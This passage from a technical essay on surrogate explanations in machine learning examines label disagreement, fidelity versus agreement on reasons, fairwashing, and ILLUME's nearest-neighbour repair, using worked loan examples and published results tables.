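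Some explanations were for the wrong label. Their K features were not enough to put the input in the class that the black box had chosen. This could easily have happened in the caffeine example. LIME's average concordance of 0.78 means an average error of 0.22, which is also the distance from the forest's score of 0.72 to the cut-off. A run that underestimated the score by slightly more would have produced an explanation of why the person is not a frequent consumer.

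This is a reason to be careful with comparisons that assume the surrogate agrees with the black box. When Piaggesi and colleagues compared ILLUME with LIME, SHAP and two rule-based methods, they treated every explanation from those four as valid, reasoning that the methods guarantee maximal fidelity. LIME doesn't guarantee this, and SHAP does only if the explanation keeps all the features.

### How often labels differ

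Concordance does not show how many inputs are disputed, but Piaggesi and colleagues report how accurately ILLUME's surrogates predict the black box's labels. These figures are from before any repair, since after repair they would all be 100%.

The first set of black boxes is synthetic. Piaggesi and colleagues generated five classifiers for each number of features and explained 2,048 inputs per classifier. When there were more than 16 features, the extra ones had no effect on the label. The table gives the percentage of labels matched by an ordinary logistic regression and by ILLUME's version, which uses transformed features.

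| Features | Of which irrelevant | Ordinary logistic surrogate | ILLUME's logistic surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 78.3 | 87.6 |
| 8 | 0 | 73.2 | 79.9 |
| 16 | 0 | 75.3 | 78.6 |
| 32 | 16 | 74.9 | 77.5 |
| 64 | 48 | 75.8 | 73.3 |

With four features, ILLUME's surrogate disagreed with the black box on about one input in eight. With 64 features, it disagreed on more than one in four and did slightly worse than the ordinary surrogate. On a separate group of synthetic rule-based classifiers, ILLUME's decision trees matched roughly 70% to 74% of labels.

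Agreement was usually higher on real data. Piaggesi and colleagues used 18 public data sets, trained black boxes on 80% of each, and tested the surrogates on the remaining 20%. These are some of the results, in percent, for LightGBM, an ensemble of decision trees:

| Data set | Ordinary logistic | ILLUME logistic | Ordinary tree | ILLUME tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 98.2 | 98.2 | 96.5 | 98.2 |
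| Churn | 87.6 | 95.8 | 98.2 | 95.7 |
| Compas | 94.4 | 94.7 | 95.8 | 95.1 |
| German credit | 88.5 | 89.0 | 81.0 | 86.0 |
| Sonar | 83.3 | 85.7 | 83.3 | 83.3 |
| Yeast | 69.4 | 76.4 | 78.5 | 78.5 |
| Wine | 58.6 | 64.2 | 70.2 | 72.2 |

Across all 18 data sets, median agreement with the black box was about 94.5% for ILLUME's logistic surrogate, or roughly one disputed input in 18, and about 91% for the ordinary logistic surrogate, or one in 11. ILLUME's logistic surrogate disagreed with the black box on about 28 of 667 test customers in the churn data (which record whether customers leave a phone company), 76 of 1,443 defendants in Compas and 465 of 1,300 wines. Agreement was lowest on wine and yeast, which have seven and ten classes, but the number of classes does not fully explain this, because ecoli has eight and had no disputes.

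The choice of surrogate matters as much as the transformation. On the churn data, replacing the ordinary logistic surrogate with an ordinary tree cut the disputes from 12.4% to 1.8% without transforming any features. This is probably because LightGBM is made of trees, so a tree fits its boundaries better than a straight line does.

These rates are probably somewhat optimistic, because Piaggesi and colleagues tuned the surrogates to maximise accuracy on the test set. The rates also depend on what else the user wants from the explanations. For wine, they list 64.2% agreement beside the score for robustness (how little explanations change between similar inputs) and 72.3% beside the score for faithfulness (whether similar black-box outputs get similar explanations). Different settings apparently did best on each score, so settings that make explanations more stable can also make more of them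 invalid.

### Who gets the wrong label

An overall rate does not show which inputs are disputed. In the churn data, about 85% of the customers stay, so a surrogate that labelled everyone "stays" would agree with an accurate black box about 85% of the time. Yet it would disagree with it on every customer the black box predicts will leave. Averaging the F1 scores of the two classes reveals this failure because it gives the small class as much weight as the large one. This surrogate would average only about 0.46.

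One of Piaggesi and colleagues' baselines applies a single linear transformation to all inputs before the logistic regression. Its predictions matched those of the black box, LightGBM, for about 87% of the churn customers, and its average F1 was 0.64. If both figures come from the same surrogate, it identified only about a quarter of the customers LightGBM predicted would leave. A company would most want to understand these customers, but most of them would have received an explanation of why they were likely to stay. ILLUME's logistic surrogate had a much higher average F1 of 0.88.

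The same thing can happen to demographic groups. The overall dispute rate d is a weighted average of the rates in each group,

d = Σ sₖ · dₖ,

where sₖ is group k's share of the inputs and dₖ its dispute rate. A single group's rate can therefore be as high as d / sₖ (or 100%, if that is lower). With the 5.3% of disputed inputs in the Compas data, a group that makes up a tenth of the defendants could have a rate of 53%. The low-debt applicants in the loan example do reach this limit.

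The gaps that Balagopalan and colleagues measured in 2022 were smaller than this worst case. Their study and *Fairness via Explanation Quality* both predate PointExplainer and ILLUME. The evaluations of these newer surrogates give averages for whole data sets, so they do not show whether the gaps have narrowed. Reporting the average hit separately for each group, and for each black-box label, would show this without further queries to the black box.

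## What disagreement does to an explanation

When the surrogate disagrees with the black box about a point, its explanation of that point looks like any other. The surrogate still produces weights, a path or a boundary, and how misleading these are depends on the kind of explanation.

### Attributions

At a disputed point, an attribution adds up to the wrong class. Take Dana, whom the black box approves with an income of 4 and a debt of 0.5. The formulas of Garreau and von Luxburg for LIME's default settings give her a starting value and two contributions:

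0.64 − 0.59 (income between 2.5 and 5) + 0.19 (debt of at most 2.5) = 0.24.

With a cut-off of 0.5, these numbers add up to a refusal. Income seems to matter about three times as much as debt and to count against Dana. In fact, the black box would approve her at any income, because her debt is below 1. The explanation is right about one thing, that low debt helps, but a loan officer who used it to explain the approval would have to cite the smaller number, for debt, and ignore the larger one, for income.

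If the display leaves out the starting value, the user can't tell that something is wrong, because contributions of −0.59 and 0.19 would fit an approval if the starting value were 0.95. Amparore and colleagues found that cutting an explanation down to a few features can also put the total in the wrong class.

### Rules

The one-question tree gives Dana the rule "if income is below 5, refuse." Anyone who knows that she got the loan will notice the contradiction, so a bad rule is easier to catch than a bad attribution. But the contradiction is hidden if software takes the conditions from the surrogate and the decision from the black box. Dana would then read that the bank approved her because her income is below 5. As a general rule this is wrong for 90% of applicants with such an income, since the black box approves only 10% of them.

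*REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) describes a tool that avoids this mistake. The user enters an input and the label to be explained, and the tool looks for a path in the surrogate tree that fits both. Where the surrogate disagrees with the black box, no path fits the black box's label, so the tool returns no rule unless the user asks about the surrogate's label instead. The researchers tested global surrogate trees with at most three questions per path on five income and credit data sets. The share of inputs that got an answer was almost the same as the tree's fidelity, ranging from 77% on German credit data, where fidelity was 76.7%, to 99% on another credit data set, where fidelity was 98.3%.

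### Counterfactuals

When a surrogate disagrees with the black box about a point, its counterfactual starts from the wrong prediction. The black box approves Dana's loan but the surrogate refuses it, so the surrogate's counterfactual is that she should raise her income to 5 to get the loan. A correct counterfactual would show that the black box will refuse her if her debt goes above 1. If she believed the surrogate, she might borrow money for a course that would raise her income, and lose her eligibility by taking on too much debt.

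The explanation also fails in the opposite case, when the black box rejects an applicant whom the surrogate approves. The surrogate's counterfactual then describes how to get refused, which is useless to the credit applicants Amparore and colleagues mention, who use explanations to find out how to get a loan.

Agreement at x doesn't guarantee a correct counterfactual either, because the two models can still disagree at the counterfactual point. Both models approve an applicant with an income of 6 and a debt of 0.5. The surrogate predicts that this applicant would lose the loan if their income fell below 5, but the black box would still approve them because of the low debt. A counterfactual therefore needs to be checked against the black box at both points.

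REASONX can check the far end. It combines a path to the opposite label with conditions set by the user, such as that age cannot decrease. The result is a contrastive rule, which describes a whole region of inputs that the surrogate labels differently from x. REASONX then tests the rule in three steps:

1. Draw 10,000 points uniformly from the region.
2. Ask the black box for their labels.
3. Report the share that have the label the rule predicts.

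If the rule fixes the value of every feature, the region is a single point and one query is enough.

In the loan example, the rule "if income is below 5, refuse" would score about 0.90, because the black box approves a tenth of that region. But if the applicant with an income of 6 adds the condition that their debt stays at 0.5, the score drops to zero. State and colleagues warn that narrowing a region can change a rule's fidelity considerably, so REASONX re-estimates it for the narrower region. A rule can also have higher fidelity than the tree it comes from. One of their surrogate trees had a fidelity of 92.1% to an XGBoost model on US census income data, while one contrastive rule from that tree scored 99.8%.

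The score is based on uniform sampling, which ignores correlations between features. Some of the 10,000 points may therefore describe unrealistic or very rare applicants, and the rule may do better or worse among real applicants than its score indicates. REASONX gives no score unless the rule fixes all categorical features and puts bounds on the continuous ones.

Sometimes a surrogate yields no counterfactual to check. On the German credit data, State and colleagues also fitted local trees, which matched 95.2% of the black box's labels but yielded a contrastive rule for only 65% of inputs. They attribute such gaps to neighbourhoods too narrow to reach the decision boundary. A surrogate trained only on refusals can label them all correctly but cannot show what an approval requires.

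Pedapati, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Global Transparent Models Consistent with Local Contrastive Explanations*, reverse the test by starting from the black box's contrast points. In their example, the black box refuses a loan to a 27-year-old with a debt of 30,000 and a salary of 50,000. It would still refuse with a debt of 20,000 but would approve with a salary of 70,000. A surrogate passes only if it matches the black box in all three cases. This is a much stricter test than agreement at x, but anyone who runs it already has a counterfactual from the black box and may not need the surrogate's.

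### Rudin's objection

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, thinks that errors like these are a reason not to use surrogates for important decisions at all. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If a surrogate matched the black box perfectly, people could use the surrogate and would not need the black box.
2. So a surrogate that serves only as an explanation must be wrong somewhere.
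3. A surrogate that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time.
4. If users don't know which tenth is wrong, they can't trust any single explanation, and so they can't trust the black box either.

The first step works for global surrogates but not for local ones, which can match the black box throughout a small region without being able to replace it. The end of the fourth step also seems hasty. A doctor might reasonably distrust a diagnostic model's explanations but still trust its diagnoses because of its track record.

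Not knowing which tenth of the explanations is wrong is a serious worry, but it's easy to find out. Whoever produces the explanation has access to both models and can compare the surrogate's output, g(x), with the black box's, b(x). This takes one query, or none if the black box has already made its decision. After the check, nine explanations in ten have the right label, and the provider knows which inputs need something else.

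This reply resolves the worry about labels if someone runs the check, but an applicant who receives a printed list of contributions can't run it. The check also leaves a tenth of people without an explanation, and they may have a lot in common. In the loan example, they are exactly the people the black box approves because their debt is low, so debt would never appear in a valid explanation.

The reply doesn't address what Rudin calls a more important misconception. A surrogate can make almost the same predictions as the black box from completely different features. Suppose a black box predicts reoffending from age and criminal history. If these correlate with race, a surrogate could match the black box's predictions fairly well with a rule that someone will be arrested because they are black, even though the black box doesn't use race.

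Rudin thinks something like this happened when the news organisation ProPublica analysed COMPAS, a commercial reoffending score. ProPublica fitted a linear model that depended on race and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may be non-linear and may not depend on race beyond its correlation with age and criminal history. Comparing labels could not have settled this, since a surrogate that uses race can still get the labels right. Rudin would rather call such models "summaries of predictions" than explanations.

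### Labels, outputs and reasons

Two models can agree about an input x at three levels. They agree on the label if they put x in the same class, on the output if their scores for x are close, and on reasons if they rely on the same features in the same way, so that changing a feature would affect both alike. They can agree on the label or the output at x without agreeing on reasons, because reasons concern what the models would do with other inputs.

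The loan example shows how a valid explanation can give the wrong reasons. Count an approval as 1 and a refusal as 0, and fit a linear surrogate by least squares:

g = 0.55 + 0.135 · (income − 5) − 0.027 · (debt − 5).

This surrogate matches the black box on about 92% of applicants, fewer than the one-question tree, but it gives Dana a score of 0.54 and so labels her correctly. If her debt rose to 1.5, the surrogate would still approve her, with a score of 0.51, but the black box would refuse her.

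*Beyond Prediction Similarity* (Mariotti, Sivaprasad and Alonso Moral, 2023) proposes ShapGAP to detect such cases. It measures the distance between the two models' SHAP contributions on the same inputs. Slides from the Barcelona Supercomputing Center (2023) give two versions, a straight-line distance and a cosine distance. The cosine version compares the signs and proportions of the contributions and ignores their overall size.

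With two features, SHAP is easy to work out by hand. It reveals Dana's features one at a time and averages each feature's effect on the chance of approval over the two possible orders. If income comes first, the chance falls from 55% to 10%, and her debt then raises it to 100%. If debt comes first, the chance rises from 55% to 100%, and income changes nothing. Income therefore gets (−0.45 + 0) / 2 = −0.225 and debt gets (0.90 + 0.45) / 2 = 0.675. The table compares this result with two surrogates.

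| Model | Starting value | Income | Debt | Dana's score | Straight-line distance | Cosine distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black box | 0.55 | −0.225 | 0.675 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Least-squares surrogate | 0.55 | −0.135 | 0.122 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| One-question tree | 0.50 | −0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.68 |

Both distances are larger for the tree, which ignores debt. The least-squares surrogate gives the right label but assigns debt less than a fifth of the contribution it has in the black box. The straight-line distance reflects this understatement much better than the cosine distance.

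Mariotti and colleagues compared ShapGAP with ordinary fidelity on healthcare and finance data. They concluded that a model can be highly accurate at its task while its explanations are unfaithful to the black box.

Few researchers test whether a surrogate's justifications match those of the black box. The review *Unifying VXAI* (2025) lists 34 works that evaluate surrogates by comparing their outputs with the black box's. A companion catalogue from DFKI, a German research centre for AI, lists only three that compare the two models' justifications, for example by measuring the overlap between their most important features.

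One obstacle is computation time. *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (2025) points out that SHAP needs thousands of evaluations per input, which is impractical when the original model is a slow simulator. If the black box is fast enough, there may be no reason not to show the user its SHAP values directly.

SHAP scores also don't always reflect a model's reasons for a decision. *The Explanation Game* (2025) reports that they can assign the most importance to irrelevant features and none to critical ones. In Dana's case, income gets a score of −0.225 although no change in her income would affect the decision. A small ShapGAP therefore shows that two models have similar SHAP scores, but not that they make decisions for the same reasons.

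Recent evidence suggests that language models can agree much more on outputs than on the reasons for them. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) asked whether open models can stand in for closed ones such as GPT-4o. They gave eleven models 3,270 yes-or-no questions, deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time, and recorded how much each deletion changed the model's preference for one answer over the other. For the median pair of models, the squared correlation was 0.718 for the preferences but 0.451 for the effects of the deletions. The correlation for deletion effects was the lower of the two in every pair.

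The models' outputs agreed partly because both models got the answer right. For Llama 3-8B and GPT-4o, Chlenski and colleagues found a squared correlation of 0.66 over all questions, but only 0.42 over questions whose true answer was yes and 0.35 over those whose true answer was no. Among questions that both models in a pair answered correctly, the gap between the two kinds of agreement could reverse. Nobody trained these models to imitate each other, so the figures may not apply to ordinary surrogates. But the test is still good because it compares how two models respond when the input changes.

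### Fairwashing

So far the mismatch in reasons has been accidental. A company could also produce it on purpose. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, use that word for creating the false impression that a model respects ethical values such as fairness. Their algorithm, LaundryML, searches for rule lists that minimise

(1 − β) · disagreement + β · unfairness + λ · length.

Disagreement is 1 minus fidelity. Unfairness is the difference between two groups' rates of positive predictions, and β sets how much it counts.

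On US census income data, the black box was a random forest with an unfairness of 0.13 between men and women. LaundryML found a rule list with an unfairness of 0.058 that still matched 90.8% of the forest's labels. When Aïvodji and colleagues ranked features by influence, gender came second for the forest and last for the rule list. On reoffending data, unfairness was 0.17 for the black box and 0.080 for the surrogate, but the surrogate matched only 74.8% of the black box's labels.

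A single surrogate like this disagrees with the black box at many inputs, and checking each input would reveal the disagreements. In the second experiment, Aïvodji and colleagues selected explanations that pass this check. For each of 2,634 women the forest had classified as low-income, they generated 50 local rule lists per setting and chose the least unfair of those that agreed with the forest about her. With β at 0.9, every woman had an agreeing rule list with an unfairness of zero. All 2,634 explanations would be valid in the minimal sense, and none would reveal any difference in treatment between men and women.

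This result may be easier to achieve than it sounds. A rule list that puts everyone nearby in the low-income class has zero unfairness and agrees with the forest about every woman in the experiment. Some of the explanations may be like this, and measuring local fidelity would show which ones.

The follow-up study is harder to dismiss because it also reports high fidelity. In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) used four data sets, several types of black box and four definitions of fairness. Their logistic regressions had less than half the unfairness of the black box, while fidelity stayed above 92% for incomes, 96% for bank marketing, 90% for credit-card defaults and 81% for reoffending. The credit-card result is less impressive because the unfairness was at most 0.04 to begin with. The reoffending models were much more unfair, at 0.14 to 0.31,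 and the loss of fidelity was larger.

High fidelity does little to prevent a surrogate from understating a gap between groups. Suppose a group makes up a third of applicants and the black box approves its members 16 percentage points less often than everyone else. A surrogate can halve the gap by approving an extra 8% of that group. Those extra approvals are 2.7% of all applicants, so fidelity could be as high as 97.3%.

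Testing the surrogate on new people would not help much either. When Aïvodji and colleagues tried this, fidelity and unfairness were about the same as before. They suggest looking at the whole range of unfairness among surrogates with similar fidelity. If the range is wide, a company can pick whichever surrogate makes it look fairest.

Counterfactuals allow a similar trick without any surrogate. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) describes a bank that favours one demographic group. The bank could tell a rejected applicant that twice the income would have got them the loan, and not mention that belonging to the favoured group would also have been enough. If doubling the income would reverse the decision, the counterfactual agrees with the black box but still hides the discrimination.

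### When the label is wrong but the reasons are right

The validity condition can also be too strict. Suppose that near some applicant the black box's score is

b = 0.30 + 0.06 · income − 0.04 · debt,

and the surrogate is identical except that it starts from 0.25. An applicant with an income of 5 and a debt of 2 gets 0.52 from the black box and 0.47 from the surrogate. The labels differ, so the explanation is invalid. Yet both weights are exactly right, and someone who only wants to know how much an extra unit of income is worth gets the correct answer.

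The same surrogate gives a wrong counterfactual. It implies that the applicant needs an income of 5.5 to be approved, when they are already approved and would stay so until their income fell below about 4.67. Its total of 0.47 is also wrong, because it corresponds to a refusal. So the condition is too strict for weights, but it is appropriate for rules, counterfactuals and any attribution that is supposed to add up to the decision.

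A small gap between scores at x does not show that the surrogate's weights are right. A gap of 0.05 could come from a harmless error in the starting value, as it does here, or from a surrogate that uses the wrong features and happens to reach a similar total. Telling these apart requires changing the input and checking whether both scores move by the same amount. Raising income by one unit, for example, should add 0.06 to each. This test only works if the black box returns scores. If it returns only labels, as in the loan example, a small gap at x can't be distinguished from a large one.

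## Borrowing the explanation of the nearest agreeing neighbour

When a surrogate and the black box disagree on an input's label, one repair is to leave the surrogate unchanged and use the explanation of a similar input on which they agree. Piaggesi and colleagues do this in ILLUME. The repair only makes sense if similar inputs have similar explanations, and the researchers designed much of ILLUME to achieve this.

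### How ILLUME produces an explanation

An ordinary logistic surrogate applies the same weights to every input, so it can't show that income matters a lot for one applicant and little for another. ILLUME also trains a single surrogate but gives different inputs different weights:

1. A three-layer neural network, the meta-encoder, takes an input x and outputs a matrix of weights, W(x).
2. Multiplying the input by its matrix gives the latent representation, z = W(x)x. This is a list of new features, each a weighted sum of the original ones. Piaggesi and colleagues tried between 2 and 32 of them.
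3. A logistic regression or decision tree learns to predict the black box's labels from z. This one surrogate serves all inputs.
4. For each input that needs an explanation, ILLUME uses W(x) to translate the surrogate's logic back into the original features.

With a logistic surrogate, the translation is simple algebra. The surrogate's score is the log-odds of a class, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the predicted probability. It equals β₀ + Σ βᵣzᵣ. Each latent feature zᵣ is itself a sum, Σ Wⱼᵣ(x)xⱼ, so the score is also

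β₀ + Σ ψⱼ(x) · xⱼ, where ψⱼ(x) = Σ βᵣ · Wⱼᵣ(x).

The weights β are the same for everyone, but W(x) is not, so the attribution ψ varies between inputs. With two latent features and surrogate weights of β₁ = 2 and β₂ = 1, for example, these invented matrix entries would produce the attribution for Alice's rejected loan application:

| Feature | Entry for z₁ | Entry for z₂ | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
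| Income | 0.4 | 0 | 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 |
| Education | 0 | 0.5 | 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 |
| Age | 0.1 | −0.4 | 2 × 0.1 − 1 × 0.4 = −0.2 |

With a decision tree, the path to a leaf gives a range for each latent feature, such as z ≥ 10. ILLUME converts this into a range for each original feature by calculating how far that feature could change on its own before z left its range. Suppose z is income plus savings, and an applicant has an income of 7 and savings of 6. Then z is 13 and either amount could fall by 3 on its own, so the rule becomes "income at least 4 and savings at least 3". This rule is easier to read than the original sum, but meeting it doesn't guarantee the decision, because someone with an income of 4 and savings of 3 meets both conditions and has a z of only 7.

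### Giving neighbours similar matrices

To train the meta-encoder, ILLUME turns distances between inputs into probabilities. For inputs i and j,

Sᵢⱼ = exp(−d(i, j)²) / Σ exp(−d(i, v)²),

where the sum runs over all inputs v other than i. Sᵢⱼ can be read as the chance that j is i's neighbour. ILLUME calculates these chances from four different distances: between the inputs (P_X), between the black box's outputs (P_Y), between the latent representations (P_Z) and between the matrices (P_W). It compares them using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(A‖B) = Σ A · log(A / B). This is zero if A and B are identical, and large if pairs that are close under A are far apart under B. The main loss has three such terms:

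- KL(P_X‖P_Z) keeps similar inputs close together in latent space.
- KL(P_Y‖P_Z) does the same for inputs with similar black-box outputs.
- KL(P_Z‖P_W) gives similar matrices to inputs that are close in latent space.

Borrowing depends most directly on KL(P_Z‖P_W). The black-box term, KL(P_Y‖P_Z), makes it easier to find a neighbour with the same label, but it also pulls approved applicants together in latent space because their outputs are the same, even when the black box approves them for different reasons.

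These terms also vary little over small distances. ILLUME measures latent distance as cosine distance, which runs from 0 to 2. Since exp(−0.1²) is 0.99, a point at distance 0.1 counts almost as much as one at distance 0. The terms therefore probably shape the overall layout more than the fine detail.

A separate stability loss deals with small changes in the input. It averages

‖J(x) − W(x)‖²

over the training inputs, where J(x) contains the rates at which z changes with each feature. If W stayed constant, J and W would be equal. Suppose instead that there is one feature and W(x) = 1 + 0.5x. At x = 2, W is 2, but z = x + 0.5x² is rising at a rate of 3. Anyone who read W as the effect of x on z would understate it by a third, and the loss penalises the gap.

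Even a stability loss of zero does not guarantee similar matrices. For example, if W(x) = (x₁/z, x₂/z), where z is the length of the vector (x₁, x₂), then J equals W everywhere because changes in the two weights offset each other. The loss is therefore zero, yet W is (0.8, 0.6) at the point (4, 3) and (0.6, 0.8) at the point (3, 4). The divergence KL(P_Z‖P_W) must penalise such cases instead.

None of these losses directly penalises the surrogate for disagreeing with the black box, because Piaggesi and colleagues train the meta-encoder before the surrogate. They leave joint training to future work.

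### The search for a neighbour

For a disputed point x, ILLUME searches its stored latent representations for the one closest to z that belongs to an input x′ with

g(z′) = b(x′) and b(x′) = b(x).

ILLUME builds an explanation of this x′, the agreeing neighbour, from z′ and W(x′) and uses it to explain x. Both the April 2025 version of the paper and the main text of the March 2026 revision describe this procedure under the name "Perfect Fidelity via Similarity Search". Piaggesi and colleagues argue that nearby points in latent space have similar matrices, so their explanations should be closely aligned.

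"Perfect fidelity" overstates the result, because the surrogate still mislabels x. The search only ensures that it labels x′ correctly.

The argument from similar matrices also has an awkward consequence for attributions. The borrowed weight for feature j differs from the weight ILLUME would have reported anyway by

ψⱼ(x′) − ψⱼ(x) = Σ βᵣ · (Wⱼᵣ(x′) − Wⱼᵣ(x)).

If the two matrices are nearly the same, as the losses are designed to make them, this difference is close to zero and the repair hardly changes the weights. If the matrices differ a lot, the repair changes the weights, but the argument for trusting the new weights no longer applies. Borrowing improves an attribution only if the neighbour's matrix is noticeably different and happens to suit x better.

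A borrowed rule can be completely different from the point's own rule even if the matrices are identical, because points on opposite sides of a threshold follow different paths through the tree.

The search may also return an odd neighbour, or none. Cosine distance compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths, so the latent points (1, 2) and (3, 6) are at distance zero. But a surrogate with the score z₁ + z₂ − 5 gives them opposite labels, since their scores are −2 and 4. If a surrogate never predicts some class, inputs that the black box assigns to that class have no agreeing neighbour. For example, if the surrogate predicts that every phone customer will stay, there is no explanation to borrow for a customer who the black box predicts will leave.

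### What Dana would borrow

The black box approves Dana (income 4, debt 0.5) because of her low debt, but the one-question tree refuses her. Suppose the search uses the original features, as Piaggesi and colleagues do when they apply the repair to ordinary surrogates. The nearest agreeing neighbour in the data has an income of 6 and a debt of 0.5. Dana therefore gets the neighbour's rule, "if income is at least 5, approve."

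This rule has the right label, but Dana's income is below 5. It also omits her low debt, which decided her case. The neighbour qualified on both income and debt, but the surrogate uses only income.

A larger data set would supply a closer neighbour, perhaps with an income of 5.01, but the rule would be the same. The black box approves the applicants most like Dana for low debt alone, and the search skips them all because the surrogate refuses them.

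Borrowing from a tree that uses the original features always gives a rule with at least one condition that the disputed point fails. If Dana met every condition on her neighbour's path, she would reach the same leaf and get the same label, so there would be no disagreement to repair. The latent rules in ILLUME have the same problem. The mismatch may be harder to see after translation into the original features, because the translated ranges come from the neighbour's matrix and are looser than the latent rule.

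Attributions have a similar problem, but it is easier to miss. The least-squares surrogate from the loan example approves Dana but refuses an applicant with an income of 3 and a debt of 0.5, whom the black box approves. If Dana is this applicant's nearest agreeing neighbour, borrowing has the following effect:

| Attribution | Starting value | Income | Debt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant's own | 0.55 | −0.270 | 0.122 | 0.40 |
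| Borrowed from Dana | 0.55 | −0.135 | 0.122 | 0.54 |

The total now corresponds to an approval, but only because it uses Dana's income instead of the applicant's. The surrogate's weights have not changed and still understate the importance of debt.

### When borrowing is sound

A borrowed explanation has to be correct for the neighbour and also apply to the disputed point. ILLUME's search checks the neighbour's label, which is a weak test of whether the explanation is correct for the neighbour, and doesn't check whether it applies to the disputed point.

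A partial check would be cheap. An explanation of x′ depends on the matrix W(x′), so one can apply that matrix to the disputed point and see whether the surrogate then gives the black-box label:

g(W(x′)x) = b(x).

This needs no new query. Suppose there is one latent feature, the surrogate's score is z − 1, and a positive score means approval. The disputed point is x = (2, 1), with a matrix of (0.3, 0.2). Its score is 0.6 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.2, a refusal, but the black box approves it. Consider two possible neighbours, both of which the black box approves:

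| Neighbour | Its matrix | Its own score | Score when its matrix is applied to x |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2.2, 1) | (0.4, 0.3) | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| (3, 1) | (0.3, 0.2) | 0.10 | −0.20 |

Both neighbours meet ILLUME's conditions. The weights of (2.2, 1) also account for the approval of x. The neighbour (3, 1) has the same weights x already had, and it gets approval only because its first feature is larger.

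Borrowed weights that pass this check give the right label, but they may not reflect how the black box reached it. Testing that requires further queries. In Dana's case one query is enough, because the black box refuses her if her debt rises to 1.5, so a rule that leaves out debt can't be the whole explanation. Checking that the label stays the same between the two points would miss this problem. The black box approves every applicant on the line from Dana to her neighbour, even though the grounds for approval change at an income of 5.

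Borrowing is safest when the surrogate's weights are right and its total is only slightly off. In the previous section's example, the surrogate's starting value was 0.05 too low, so an applicant with an income of 5 and a debt of 2 is disputed, while one with an income of 6 and the same debt is not. The weights are correct for both applicants, so borrowing them is sound but changes nothing. Borrowing the counterfactual would still be a mistake. Under the surrogate, the neighbour would lose the loan if their income fell below 5.5, but the disputed applicant has the loan with an income of 5.

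### How good the explanations are

An explanation can only be worth borrowing if it was good in the first place. To test this, Piaggesi and colleagues used synthetic classifiers from a framework called SENECA, whose true reasons are known. For attributions, they calculated the cosine similarity between the explanation and the true weights, which is 1 if the two have the same proportions and 0 if they are unrelated. These are the averages:

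| Features | Of which irrelevant | ILLUME | Ordinary logistic | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.588 | 0.275 | 0.420 | 0.303 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.476 | 0.217 | 0.267 | 0.350 |
| 16 | 0 | 0.181 | 0.107 | 0.102 | 0.030 |
| 32 | 16 | 0.133 | 0.092 | 0.076 | 0.031 |
| 64 | 48 | 0.077 | 0.080 | 0.054 | 0.030 |

ILLUME clearly outperforms the other methods when there are few features, but with 16 or more, its scores are closer to those of an unrelated explanation than to those of a correct one. Its surrogate still matched most of the black box's labels. So an agreeing neighbour's explanation may well have little to do with how the black box makes its predictions, and borrowing copies that explanation to the instance where the surrogate disagrees.

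For rules, the score measures how close an explanation's bounds are to the true ones, again with a maximum of 1. The score for ILLUME's trees fell from 0.531 with four features to 0.166 with 64. Ordinary trees did slightly better at every number of features, falling from 0.545 to 0.227. Piaggesi and colleagues expected this, because the synthetic classifiers are based on trees that use the original features.

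The true reasons are unknown for real data, so they used two substitutes. Robustness compares the explanation of each input with those of its nearest neighbours that have the same black-box label. It takes the least similar one, and averages the result over neighbourhoods of 1 to 20 inputs. Faithfulness is a rank correlation that is high if inputs with similar black-box outputs have similar explanations. The revision covers 18 data sets and three black boxes, all ensembles of trees: XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost. Piaggesi and colleagues picked the best settings for each score separately and report these averages:

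| Method | Explanation | Robustness | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILLUME | attribution | 0.959 | 0.656 |
| One matrix for all inputs | attribution | 0.494 | 0.496 |
| Ordinary logistic | attribution | 0.414 | 0.485 |
| LIME | attribution | 0.978 | 0.230 |
| SHAP | attribution | 0.373 | 0.663 |
| ILLUME | rule | 0.505 | 0.658 |
| One matrix for all inputs | rule | 0.672 | 0.626 |
| Ordinary tree | rule | 0.439 | 0.605 |
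| LORE | rule | 0.225 | 0.500 |
| Anchor | rule | 0.221 | 0.600 |

For attributions, ILLUME is close to the best method on both robustness and faithfulness, while LIME and SHAP each do well on only one. Removing the stability loss reduced ILLUME's robustness from 0.959 to 0.863, and removing the black-box term reduced its faithfulness from 0.656 to 0.397. The losses therefore seem to work as intended.

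Neighbouring inputs have almost the same attributions (robustness score 0.959), so borrowing a neighbour's will usually change little. Their rules are much less alike (0.505), so a borrowed rule can really change the explanation, but there is less reason to assume that it suits the disputed point.

### What the experiments leave out

Piaggesi and colleagues test versions of ILLUME without the stability loss, without the black-box term and with a single matrix for all inputs. They don't report a version without borrowing, so their results don't show whether borrowing makes explanations better or worse.

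Borrowing may raise the scores without improving the explanations. Two disputed points that borrow from the same neighbour get identical explanations, so they count as perfectly similar. They also have the same black-box label, which can raise faithfulness too. The effect should be small on a typical real data set, where few inputs are disputed. It could be much larger for the wine data, where robustness was 0.943 although the surrogate got more than a third of the labels wrong. Faithfulness there was at most 0.152, even with settings chosen for that score.

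The missing comparison would be easy to make. One could score the explanations of only the disputed inputs against the true weights, before and after borrowing, since the repair doesn't affect the others. With four features, about 250 of the 2,048 inputs to each synthetic classifier are disputed.

Piaggesi and colleagues also treated the competing methods unevenly. They applied borrowing to the other global surrogates to make the comparison fair, but they trusted every explanation from LIME, SHAP, LORE and Anchor. Trusting Anchor is reasonable, at least for the label. Anchor looks for conditions that x meets and under which the black box nearly always gives the same label as it gives x, so the rule has the right label by construction. But LORE's local tree can mislabel x, and so can LIME, as the LEAF experiments showed. Piaggesi and colleagues themselves list "misleading behaviors" among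 the limitations of local explainers.

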